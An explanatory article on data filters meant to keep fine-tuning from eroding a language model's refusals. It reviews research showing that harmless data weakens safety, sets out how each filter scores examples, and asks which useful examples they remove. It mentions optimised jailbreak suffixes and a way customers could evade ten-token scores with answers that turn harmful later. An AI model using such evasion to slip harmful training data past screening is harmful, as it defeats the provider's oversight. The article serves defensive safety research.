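# Task performance lost when safety filters remove useful fine-tuning examples

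## What does a safety filter do to a fine-tuning dataset?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on example prompts and answers, usually to adapt it to a task such as answering medical questions or writing code. A safety filter scores each example by how much it is expected to damage the model's safety, then deletes the worst-scoring share before training starts. Researchers proposed such filters after a 2023 finding that training data with nothing harmful in it can still make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Many of the deleted examples are useful for learning the task, so the model may perform it less well without them.

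### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Companies first train a chat model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The two common methods for this second stage are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. Researchers call a model with this training *aligned*.

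Fine-tuning takes an aligned model with weights $\theta$ and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the dataset's answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big)$$

where $u_i$ is the user's prompt, $s_i$ the standing instructions that precede it, and $a_i$ the answer in the dataset. No part of the sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals.

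Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They made a single pass over the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate every response for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses rated 5.

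| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. The paper suggests that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that the goal of being helpful may conflict with the goal of being harmless, but it doesn't decide between these explanations.

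Newer models show the same effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 10,000 Alpaca examples and tested them on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests. The share of requests answered rose from 11% to 61.75% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 9.5% to 61.75% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It rose only from 12.75% to 23.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the first, so the damage varies a lot between models.

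Filtering only makes sense if some examples do more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found evidence of this in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of just 100 Alpaca examples. The model gave fully harmful answers to 13% of the test requests after training on 100 random examples, and to 71% after training on 100 that one of their scores had selected. The selected examples contained no harmful content either. A safety-degrading example is one that looks harmless but is likely to make the model more compliant with harmful requests.

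### Three things to measure

The percentages above are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. The rate depends a good deal on how the responses are marked. He and colleagues use both a phrase search, which counts every response without refusal wording, and a GPT-3.5 marker, which counts only responses with the highest harm rating. For the same models, fine-tuned on 100 Dolly examples, the phrase search gave 74.4% and GPT-3.5 gave 53.3%. Other papers use trained classifiers, and *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) also attaches to each harmful request a string of characters optimised to break the refusal. Rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which filter is better, and comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable.

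Task accuracy is the share of test questions a model answers correctly on the task it was fine-tuned for. For example, in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code, medical and mathematical data, and tested them respectively on programming problems, questions about biomedical research and competition mathematics.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as when a model won't explain how to kill a computer process. Evaluations have to measure it alongside the attack success rate, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Reddy and colleagues measure over-refusal with ORBench, a collection of harmless requests that look suspicious.

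### Score, rank, cut, train

All the filters in this literature follow the same routine. Suppose a small firm has ten examples for training a household assistant. The scores in the table are invented but follow the same patterns as real ones. The gradient score represents a filter that estimates how training on the example would change the model. The judge's score represents a filter that reads the text and rates it from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe).

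| Prompt | Answer in the dataset | Gradient score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give me five ways to save water | A numbered list | 0.42 | 0 |
| A $40 shirt is 25% off. What do I pay? | 40 × 0.75 = 30 dollars | 0.35 | 0 |
| How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day? | A dose, with no advice to ask a doctor | 0.12 | 2 |
| Summarise this news story | Two sentences | 0.08 | 0 |
| Write a birthday message for my aunt | A short greeting | 0.03 | 0 |
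| Is a tomato a fruit? | Yes, with a reason | 0.01 | 0 |
| How do you say "good morning" in French? | "Bonjour" | −0.02 | 0 |
| Make this email more polite | A rewritten email | −0.06 | 0 |
| Why is the sky blue? | A paragraph on scattered light | −0.11 | 0 |
| Which lottery numbers will win on Saturday? | "I can't predict that" | −0.30 | 0 |

The firm deletes the examples with the highest scores, and the removal rate is the share it deletes. At a removal rate of 20%, the gradient filter removes two of the ten examples, the water-saving list and the discount sum. The firm trains on the other eight, which contain no arithmetic. The lottery answer is the safest of the ten by this score because it reads like a refusal. Real filters also often rank numbered lists and worked sums near the top.

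The outcome is different with the judge's scores: the filter deletes the ibuprofen answer first, then picks the second example at random because the nine candidates all score 0.

A filter with a removal rate of 20% deletes a fifth of any dataset, even one in which no example does any harm. The 20% figure has little theoretical basis. Li and colleagues, who delete 2,000 of 10,000 examples, adopted it from *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and Zhang and colleagues adopted it from both papers. Reddy and colleagues also use 20%, though they tried 5%, 10% and 40% on one model as well.

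A developer can score the data with one model and train a different one. Reddy and colleagues scored their data with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, then trained larger models from three families on the examples that were left. Scoring with a small model saves a great deal of computing, but the score can't reflect what the trained model can already do and what it still needs to learn.

### How each filter computes its score

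Most of the filters need a reference set of harmful requests with harmful answers, and usually the same requests with refusals. They differ in which trace of the training example they compare with that set.

Bidirectional anchoring, the method of He and colleagues, works with gradients. The gradient of an example, $g(z)$, describes the direction in which training on example $z$ would push the model's weights. Take one small training step on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, the training loss on any other example $z'$ falls by

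$$\eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. If $z'$ is a harmful answer, a large value means that a step on $z$ also makes the harmful answer more likely. So the method averages the gradients of ten harmful answers into $g_{\text{harm}}$, averages those of ten safe replies to the same requests into $g_{\text{safe}}$, and computes

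$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The gradients cover only the first ten tokens (word pieces) of each answer, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help. He and colleagues also rescale the gradients, because the raw ones were biased towards short examples. The subtraction is essential. Without it, training on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much harm as training on the 100 highest-scoring, with attack success rates of 53.1% and 46.6%. The rates were 3.8% for the lowest-scoring 100 and 66.5% for the highest-scoring when the subtraction was included. The paper used the score to find dangerous examples and left defences to others, who have since used it as a filter.

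LARF, short for layer-aware representation filtering and the work of Li and colleagues, keeps the subtraction and drops the gradients. It uses activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads an example. A model computes them layer by layer, and LARF first looks for the layer with the strongest hold on refusals. It strengthens and weakens each layer's weights by 10% and 20%, counts how many requests from an over-refusal test set the model then refuses, and picks the layer where the count moves most: the 13th in Llama 3, the 18th in Qwen2.5. With $r(z)$ for the activations at that layer on the example's last token, and $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ for the averages over the reference examples, the score is

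$$\text{score}(z) = \cos\big(r(z),\, r_{\text{unsafe}}\big) - \cos\big(r(z),\, r_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

LARF is a representation filter, and its main advantage is that it needs little compute. In Li and colleagues' own timings, it processed Alpaca in half an hour on one graphics processor, while bidirectional anchoring took three hours on four.

DataShield is also a representation filter, but it asks how far the training answer departs from what the model would have done anyway. Zhang and colleagues came to it through an analysis of Llama 3, in which the fine-tuned model still told harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, while its general tendency to comply had gone up. They therefore look for a direction of compliance. From 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, they take the average activations over the harmful answers and subtract the average over the refusals,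 which gives a vector $v$. For a training prompt with dataset answer $y'$, where the original model would have answered $y$, the compliance shift score is

$$\text{score} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

with $h$ for the average activations over an answer. Generating $y$ for every prompt would be slow, so in practice the activations at the end of the prompt stand in for it. DataShield picks its layer by how cleanly the harmful answers and the refusals separate there, and arrives at layers 14, 14 and 19 for the three models on which LARF settles on 13, 13 and 18. Two quite different tests landing almost in the same place is some reassurance that the layer is a real feature of these models.

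SEAL, from Shen and colleagues, has no fixed formula for a single example. It learns a weight $w_i$ for every example by solving two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{safe}}\big(\hat\theta_w\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_w\ \text{minimises}\ \sum_{i} w_i\, L(\theta, z_i)$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains a model $\hat\theta_w$ on the weighted task examples $z_i$, where $L$ is the loss on a single example. The outer problem adjusts the weights until that model also has a low average loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ on a separate set of safe answers. In practice, SEAL trains two copies of the model at the same time, one on both the safe and task data and the other on the task data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with safety, and its weight drops. The developer then keeps the examples with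 the highest weights.

SimpleLoRIF is a gradient filter for datasets too large for bidirectional anchoring. Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compress them hard: for each layer, a random projection shrinks the gradient to a 32-by-32 table, and two short vectors $u$ and $v$ then approximate the table, so that 64 numbers do the work of 1,024. The similarity between a training example $x$ and an unsafe answer $t$ is a sum over layers $\ell$:

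$$s(x,t)=\sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell^{x}\cdot u_\ell^{t}\big)\big(v_\ell^{x}\cdot v_\ell^{t}\big)$$

The reference set holds 43,469 unsafe answers. SimpleLoRIF groups them into clusters and scores each training example by its average similarity to the nearest cluster. Embedding the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open dataset for training chat models, took about an hour on eight processors. SimpleLoRIF uses whole examples rather than just ten tokens. It also has no refusal term, which the method of He and colleagues needed. A clustered reference set thousands of times larger may make up for the missing term, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether it does.

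A content judge, by contrast, is a language model or classifier that reads each example and rates how unsafe the text looks. The judge that Reddy and colleagues use for comparison, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, gives each example the highest score that applies on a written rubric. Mild profanity scores 1, mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer scores 2, detailed advice that could lead to harm scores 4, and hate speech or instructions for a crime score 5. With only six possible scores for almost a million examples, ties are unavoidable, and random draws break them at the cut-off. These draws probably determine much of what is removed. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven parts of Tulu 3, which cover material as varied as code, tables, science and mathematics. Random selection among examples with equal scores would produce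 about the same rates.

### What the scores leave out

Bidirectional anchoring, LARF, DataShield and SimpleLoRIF measure closeness to harmful or compliant answers, and the content judge measures how the text looks. None of these formulas has a term for how useful an example is to the task. If the safety scores are equal, these filters treat a rare example that teaches something the rest of the dataset lacks the same as a near-copy of fifty others.

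SEAL is a partial exception, since its inner problem fits the model to the task data. But the outer problem, which sets the weights, counts only the loss on safe answers, so an example's usefulness doesn't count there. A version of SEAL that uses less memory may even work against useful examples. In this version, Shen and colleagues drop the second copy of the model and assume that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly. An example's weight then falls in proportion to the remaining copy's loss on it. That loss can be high because the example conflicts with safety or because it is hard, and hard examples are often the ones worth learning from.

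Safety filters could in principle also account for how useful an example is to the task. The gradient comparison in bidirectional anchoring is a simplified form of LESS, an earlier method that selects training data by its similarity to a few examples of a target task. A developer could run the comparison once against harmful answers and once against good answers to the task, then delete only the examples that resemble the harmful answers and don't resemble the good ones. Current filters don't measure usefulness to the task, so developers discover any loss of skill only by testing the trained model. The loss has mostly been small when filters removed up to a fifth of the data.

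### Who runs the filter, and who bears the loss

In fine-tuning as a service, a customer uploads a dataset, and a provider such as OpenAI trains its model on the data and hosts the result. Shen and colleagues suggest using SEAL here because providers already have the safe data it needs. Providers have long screened customers' data, but they have done so by checking the text. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool in 2023, it flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers, and the fine-tuning service's own screening stopped none of them. The text shows even less sign of harm when the example is a sum about shopping. Providers also have to account for customers who want to evade the filter. Li and colleagues point out that if a score is based on only ten tokens, a customer could evade it with an answer that starts innocently and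 turns harmful later.

Filtering protects the provider from having a model help with crimes under its name, but the customer bears any resulting loss of accuracy. A customer with no bad intentions may pay for 10,000 examples and get a model trained on 8,000 of them. The provider usually has no test for the customer's task, so it can't easily notice the loss. Unless the provider reports the deletions, the customer can't trace the loss to them.

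In the other setting, a developer cleans its own training mixture, as Reddy and colleagues did with Tulu 3. They suggest, for example, screening a new set of tool-use examples before merging it with the rest. This developer bears the loss itself and can limit it. It can measure task accuracy with and without the filter, lower the removal rate, or exempt the data that matters most to the product. Reddy and colleagues released their scores along with a tool for making such choices. But anyone who later builds on a filtered dataset or model inherits the first developer's choices, including those made for a different task.

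## Which useful examples do the filters remove?

Most of the examples that safety filters rank as riskiest are ordinary fine-tuning data. Four studies examined them and found numbered lists, worked arithmetic problems, long answers to open questions, simple coding tasks and even refusals. Three of the studies attribute the high risk rankings to long or structured answers, while the fourth found that its filter was more likely to remove short, direct ones. Filters that judge content remove a different mix, including medical, legal and financial advice.

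### Lists, sums and one-word answers

He et al. read the 100 Alpaca examples that their gradient score ranked highest. They had already used keywords to remove malicious prompts and refusals, so the remaining examples looked harmless. When their ten harmful reference examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 prompts asked for a list, and many others asked for a multi-step process or a choice of several items. When the ten references were hate speech, 32 of the 100 were sums or unit conversions. On Dolly, about half of the top examples had answers that started as lists. They also tried a representation score, and its highest-ranked Alpaca examples were all lists or bullet points, such as five ways to motivate yourself.

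Some of the examples that the gradient score ranked highly were very short. One was a request for three planets, with the answer "Mercury, Venus, and Earth", and another was a sum with just "8" as the answer.

A feature can be common among high-scoring examples without causing damage, so He and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first, they used keywords such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate" to find list and maths prompts in Alpaca, then trained on 100 random examples of each kind. In the second, they took 100 random examples of any kind and rewrote the answers as lists, for example by adding "1." at the start.

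| 100 training examples from Alpaca | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| Random maths | 56.3% |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The rewriting experiment is the best evidence in these studies that a feature of harmless examples causes the damage, because only the layout of the answers changed. But it covers one model and a very small training set.

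Some fine-tuning datasets contain only maths problems, so a developer who wants a better maths model can't filter them all out. Yet these problems can make a model less safe. He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the attack success rate reached 41.0%, though it varied widely between runs. A filter therefore has to separate the riskier problems from the safer ones, and the representation score did this badly. The attack success rate was 18.3% after training on the 100 GSM8K problems that the score ranked riskiest, and 47.3% after training on the 100 that it ranked safest. A filter using this score would have removed good maths problems and kept the ones that did more harm.

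### Longer answers and open questions

Li and colleagues counted features of the examples instead of reading them. They used LARF with three models to rank the examples in each of five datasets, then compared the 1,000 worst-scoring examples in each dataset with that dataset's average. The ranges in the table span the results from the three models.

| Dataset | Point-by-point answers per 1,000: average | Point-by-point answers per 1,000: worst-scoring | Length in tokens: average | Length in tokens: worst-scoring |
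|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 276 | 516–872 | 138 | 333–354 |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 80 | 177–222 | 75 | 225–320 |
| Magicoder (code) | 259 | 288–629 | 361 | 452–479 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 1.5 | 3–4 | 54 | 82–93 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 7 | 21–28 | 181 | 265–364 |

The worst-scoring examples include more point-by-point answers than average in every row, but this matters much less outside Alpaca. Almost no PubMedQA answers are in points, so a filter that deletes three or four of them loses very little. Length is the more general pattern. The worst-scoring medical answers are at least 50% longer than average, and the worst-scoring maths solutions are up to twice as long as average. LARF therefore probably removes many of the fullest explanations from specialised data.

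Zhang and colleagues also found longer answers among the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield scored as riskiest. Dolly labels each example by type, and brainstorming, general questions and open questions made up a much larger share of the high-risk examples than of the low-risk ones. Classification, information extraction and closed questions, whose answers are in a passage supplied with the prompt, dominated the low-risk examples. The pattern held for all three of their models. One high-risk example is a long personal reflection on being a parent. Low-risk ones include a question about where Keanu Reeves's family comes from, with his biography attached, and the statement that cats don't have wings.

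Whether the filter removes an answer might depend on the answer's length or its type. The two are hard to separate because a brainstorming answer is nearly always longer than a classification label, and the study doesn't compare long and short answers of the same type.

Some of the high-risk examples aren't very useful. One explains how to fake a fever by holding a thermometer to a light bulb, and another lists quick ways to lose all your money. Zhang and colleagues also ranked Dolly with Llama Guard, a classifier that checks text for unsafe content. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard ranked worst gave an attack success rate of 82.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 37% for 1,000 random examples and 91% for the examples DataShield chose. So for Llama 3, at least on this dataset, much of the risk is visible in the text. Much less of it was visible for Llama 3.1, where the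 attack success rate was 40.75% with Llama Guard's examples and 84.75% with DataShield's.

These descriptions all come from the extreme end of the ranking. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so the 100 that He and colleagues read are the top 0.2%, and a list of 1,000 is the top 2%. A filter that removes 20% of the dataset would delete more than 10,000 examples, most of them probably closer to the average example than the ones the papers describe.

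### What a 20% cut took from Tulu 3

Of the four papers, only the one by Reddy and colleagues describes a whole 20% cut. They used SimpleLoRIF to score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 against unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset that pairs prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They deleted the highest-scoring fifth, about 188,000 examples, and named the remaining data SafeTulu. They made a second version of the same size with their content judge.

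Tulu 3 is a mixture of many smaller datasets. Both filters ranked examples across the whole mixture, so they could remove far more from one dataset than from another.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Content | Gradient filter removed | Content judge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Maths problems, solved with Python | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| PersonaHub | Tasks written for invented people | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Aya | Instructions in many languages | 11.7% | 19.2% |
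| Personas Math | Maths problems about invented people | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca | Programming | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| WildChat | Real users' conversations with a chatbot | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| TableGPT | Questions about tables | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| OpenMathInstruct, GSM8K part | Grade-school word problems | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| SciRIFF | Tasks on scientific papers | 21.3% | 15.7% |
| FLAN | Older language tasks, recast as instructions | 22.1% | 17.0% |
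| No Robots | Instructions and answers written by people | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenAssistant and very small sets | Mostly volunteers' conversations | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Safety training | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| WildGuardMix | Safety training | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| Hard-coded prompts | Questions about the model's own identity | 54.2% | 87.5% |

The gradient filter removed more than twice as large a share of the grade-school problems as of NuminaMath. Among the parts of the data not meant for safety training, the hard-coded prompts about the model's identity lost the largest share, followed by the OpenAssistant group and No Robots, where people wrote much of the text. Human-written examples are expensive to replace, so a developer would want to know about these losses before training.

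Most of the judge's deletion rates vary much less. The lowest are all close to 15.5%, which again suggests random deletion among examples with a score of 0. If the judge deleted every example to which it gave a nonzero score and 15.5% of the rest, an overall rate of 20% would mean that only about 5% of Tulu 3 had nonzero scores. Nearly three-quarters of the deletions would then be random, and the useful examples removed would mostly resemble a random sample of the dataset.

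To find out what led the gradient filter to delete examples, Reddy and colleagues compared the words in deleted and kept examples within each part. They found no clear pattern in many parts. Where they found one, they divided the removal rate of examples with the feature by the part's overall removal rate. The last column below gives the approximate removal rate for examples with the feature, which is this ratio multiplied by the part's overall rate.

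| Part | Feature | Ratio | Removal rate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Python error message | 1.71 | 14% |
| PersonaHub | "Write a Python function" task | 1.74 | 16% |
| PersonaHub | Modelling with calculus | 0.51 | 5% |
| CodeAlpaca | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 | 30% |
| CodeAlpaca | Runnable code in the answer | 0.89 | 15% |
| GSM8K part | Long repeating decimal | 0.36 | 7% |
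| Personas Math | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 | 12% |

The filter kept about 86% of the NuminaMath examples with an error message, so the loss is smaller than the ratios make it sound. The removed examples are still useful. In a typical one, the first attempt at running code fails, and the model identifies the error and continues. Anyone building a coding assistant would want to keep that skill.

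In the maths data, the filter tended to delete word problems solved through a series of simple calculations, such as working out when a cherry tree will bloom. It more often kept problems solved by setting up an equation and simplifying it. In most of the dataset, though, the deleted examples look fairly ordinary, such as a WildChat conversation consisting of "hi" and an offer of help.

The filter also removed English examples disproportionately, at 1.46 times the overall rate in WildChat and 1.73 times in Aya, where only 6.7% of the data is English. Reddy and colleagues found this odd because other researchers have reported that fine-tuning in languages other than English can weaken safety. They suggest that Tulu 3 may be very clean. A simpler possible explanation is that SafeRLHF is in English, so English examples resemble its reference answers partly because they share a language.

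The most surprising deletions are from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which are included to teach the model when to refuse. The gradient filter removed about 40% of each. One of the deleted WildJailbreak examples is a request for illegal pornography with the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." In an example that was kept, the reply refuses to help with a dogfight and then suggests legal ways to spend time with dogs. The judge can delete good refusals because it scores the prompt and answer together, and a harmful prompt alone can lower the score. SimpleLoRIF has no refusal term to count a good refusal as safe. Models trained on SafeTulu still resisted attacks better than models trained on all of Tulu 3, so these losses didn't outweigh the gains.

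### Long answers or direct ones?

LARF and DataShield rank long answers as the riskiest, while SimpleLoRIF often deletes shorter examples. In six of the eleven major parts of Tulu 3, the examples it deleted were at least 20% shorter than those it kept. They were 40% shorter in TableGPT and 29% shorter in No Robots. Based on these lengths and the features above, Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct examples may do more damage than elaborate ones.

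The two findings overlap more than they seem to. A list of five tips for saving money is long by Alpaca's standards, but it is also direct, because it starts at once and involves no reasoning. SimpleLoRIF also removed some long examples. Those it removed from WildChat were 11% longer than those it kept, and the architecture discussions it removed from CodeAlpaca include detailed sequential guides, much like the point-by-point answers that LARF flagged in Magicoder. The "elaborate" examples include sums with a long repeating decimal, where a row of forty threes adds little reasoning. A model can already predict most of those digits, so they may produce only a weak gradient.

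The maths results are harder to reconcile. The MetaMath solutions that LARF scores worst are 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average, whereas the solutions SimpleLoRIF deleted from the two sets of word problems are 3% and 5% shorter than those it kept. The problems differ in difficulty, since Li and colleagues drew theirs from competition mathematics, but it isn't obvious why that would reverse the difference in length.

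DataShield, LARF and SimpleLoRIF all have access to the full answer but still disagree about length, so how much of the answer each filter uses doesn't explain the conflict. He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens, which aren't enough to tell whether an answer runs to 20 words or 500. That may be why their picks include both lists and one-word answers.

The reference examples more likely explain which useful examples a filter removes. Using the same model and score, He et al. found mostly lists with one set of ten harmful answers and a large share of maths with another. If a filter's harmful reference answers are long lists, similarity to them will partly measure length and layout.

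The refusals in the reference set probably matter even more. Refusals tend to be short, and LARF and DataShield both subtract similarity to refusals from an example's score, so they should rate short answers as safer. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF scores lowest average 26 to 48 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. SimpleLoRIF subtracts nothing, so neither short answers nor actual refusals get a lower score for resembling refusals. This would explain both why the examples it deletes are shorter and why safety training is lost.

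The bias of raw gradients towards short examples, which He and colleagues corrected by rescaling, may also affect which examples are removed. Reddy and colleagues' formula for their removal score is a plain product without that correction, although they mention normalising in a remark about clustering. An uncorrected bias would rank short examples higher for removal whatever they contained. It can't fully explain the removals, because the examples deleted from WildChat and CodeAlpaca were longer than the rest.

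How far down the ranking each description goes may also contribute. LARF's and DataShield's descriptions cover only the most extreme examples, while SimpleLoRIF's cover the top 20%. Long lists could dominate the top 2% and be much less common in the next 18%.

Reddy and colleagues could test several of these explanations with data they already have. They also filtered Tulu 3 with bidirectional anchoring, which does have a refusal term, but they break down the deletions only for SimpleLoRIF and the judge. If bidirectional anchoring removed longer answers from the same dataset, the choice of filter would be responsible. If it too removed short answers, the dataset would be the more likely cause. The missing refusal term looks like the best explanation, but nobody has tested it.

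### Why would a harmless answer weaken refusals?

All four papers offer similar explanations. A list of tips or a worked sum immediately gives the user what they asked for, unlike a refusal, which is short and opens with an apology. Training on many such lists and sums may strengthen a model's general tendency to comply, including with harmful requests.

He and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the first few words of the answer, where something like "1. The first step is" replaces "I'm sorry, but". Their fine-tuned models did answer harmful requests with numbered steps. They also measured how similar the gradients of different examples were to those of harmful answers. The similarity was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and about −0.04 for random examples. These values are small, but they have the expected signs. Li and colleagues emphasize length more, and suggest that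 long, structured answers disrupt the model's tendency to refuse briefly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the habit in the activations of Llama 3. They compared two directions, one separating harmless prompts from harmful ones and one separating compliant answers from refusals. The two were almost at right angles in the middle layers, which suggests that assessing a request and complying with it are partly separate processes in the model. On harmful prompts from DirectHarm4, harmless fine-tuning moved the activations far towards compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. In another test, training on high-risk examples changed the model's predictions on harmful requests most in the first few tokens, as He and colleagues would expect.

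This is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning makes a model more compliant, but much weaker evidence about which examples are responsible. To check that their score measures compliance, Zhang and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's ratings across several datasets and found a correlation above 0.9. However, each dataset supplied acceptances and refusals, and for Alpaca and Dolly these were stock phrases such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted". The test shows that the score can distinguish acceptances from refusals. Filtering is harder because it requires ranking thousands of ordinary answers that all comply with the request.

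The explanation is also very flexible, since it can account for risk in both long answers, which are unlike short refusals, and short answers, which comply straight away. Almost every answer in Alpaca complies with its prompt, yet 100 random ones did far less damage than the same answers in list form, so something about the format must matter as well as compliance.

Apart from the experiments with lists and maths, the evidence on features is correlational. LARF and DataShield show that training on their worst-scoring examples does damage as a group, but they didn't vary length or question type separately. Reddy and colleagues call their patterns "suggestive rather than established" and propose a direct test in which only the NuminaMath examples with Python errors are deleted and the model is retrained to see whether the attack success rate falls. Until someone runs tests like this, a developer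 has little reason to delete error messages or word problems as a category.

### How a content judge marks down expert advice

Content judges remove useful examples because of what the examples are about, not because of how training on them changes the model. Reddy and colleagues gave their judge a rubric that marks down certain subjects, many of which come up in professional work. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

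| Score | What the rubric penalises | A useful answer that could receive the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual mention of a stressful topic | Advice on returning to work after a bereavement |
| 2 | Mild medical, legal or financial advice with no disclaimer or professional endorsement | The usual adult dose of a common painkiller |
| 3 | Brief mention of self-harm, weapons or crimes | Questions a nurse should ask a patient who may be suicidal |
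| 4 | Detailed medical, legal or financial advice that could lead to harm | A schedule for reducing a strong medicine |

Because a text receives the highest score that applies to any part of it, a single sentence can raise the score of the whole text. To score 0, a text has to suit all audiences, including children. The rubric requires a brief reason with each score, and its sample reasons include "financial advice" alongside "hate speech" and "WMD". The scoring doesn't consider whether advice is correct. A pharmacist's careful answer can receive the same score as a reckless guess, and the guess may be scored as safer if it ends by suggesting a visit to a doctor.

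The flat removal rates suggest that the cut-off fell among the examples with a score of 0. If so, the mark matters a great deal, because every example with a score of 1 or more would be deleted, while an example with a score of 0 would have only about a 15% chance of deletion. One line of disclaimer could determine whether a short medical answer is kept. The remaining training examples would contain plenty of hedged advice and very little unhedged advice.

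Reddy and colleagues don't report how much expert advice their judge removed, and Tulu 3 has no separate medical or legal subset to check. The judge removed relatively little technical material, including 15.7% of the tasks on scientific papers and about the same share for code and maths, so scientific content doesn't seem to lower a score by itself. Answers that tell a particular person what to do are at greater risk of removal, and they are the main content of a dataset for a medical or legal assistant.

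Filters that use reference examples could also penalise expert advice. Li and colleagues took five harmful examples from each of 20 categories, including "Tailored Financial Advice". A sound answer about pensions may resemble the five financial examples just because it is also about money. None of their five datasets is financial, so the size of this effect is unknown.

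## How can a filter's damage be told apart from the effect of having less data?

Suppose a developer deletes a fifth of a dataset, retrains the model and sees its task score fall by two points. The filter may have removed valuable examples, or the model may just have needed more data, in which case deleting any other fifth would have lowered the score just as much. To find out which, researchers train another model, called the random-removal control, after deleting the same number of examples at random.

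### How deletion changes a score

Most obviously, filtering leaves the model fewer examples to learn from. The effect on training depends on how the developer sets its length. Zhang and colleagues make three passes over their data. With 16 examples per step, their setting for a single processor, 10,000 examples take 1,875 steps and 8,000 take 1,500, so a model trained on filtered data also gets a fifth fewer steps. Reddy and colleagues list 2,297 steps for all their runs. If every run used that number, their models trained on filtered data trained for as long as the others and saw each remaining example about 25% more often.

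A filter can also delete most of the examples of one topic or skill. In the invented dataset of ten household examples, the gradient filter deleted the only one with arithmetic. Deleting two of the ten at random would remove that example only one time in five. If 50 examples in a large dataset teach a rare skill, deleting 20% of the data at random nearly always leaves between 34 and 46 of them. A filter could delete all 50, because examples that teach the same skill often resemble each other and get similar scores.

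The model also learns from its data how to lay out an answer. If a filter deletes most of the step-by-step solutions in a maths dataset, the model may start answering in one line without working through the steps, and so make more mistakes. Or it may still solve the problems but put the result where the marking program doesn't check. Both changes lower the score, but only the first is a loss of skill.

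Some deletions should raise the score because the deleted examples were poor. One Dolly answer that DataShield ranked as high-risk is about quick ways to lose all your money, but it opens with two sentences on whether a premise entails a hypothesis. They look like a leftover from a different task, and a model gains nothing from learning to write them.

### Quantity and composition

With the random-removal control, a developer can split the total change in a task score into two parts:

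$$\underbrace{S_{\text{filtered}}-S_{\text{full}}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{full}})}_{\text{quantity effect}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{filtered}}-S_{\text{random}})}_{\text{composition effect}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is the score of the model trained on all the data, $S_{\text{random}}$ the score of the control and $S_{\text{filtered}}$ the score after filtering. The quantity effect is the change in score from training on fewer examples, regardless of which ones are removed. The composition effect is the further change from which examples the filter removes. If the three scores were 60, 59 and 56, the model would have lost four points, one from quantity and three from composition.

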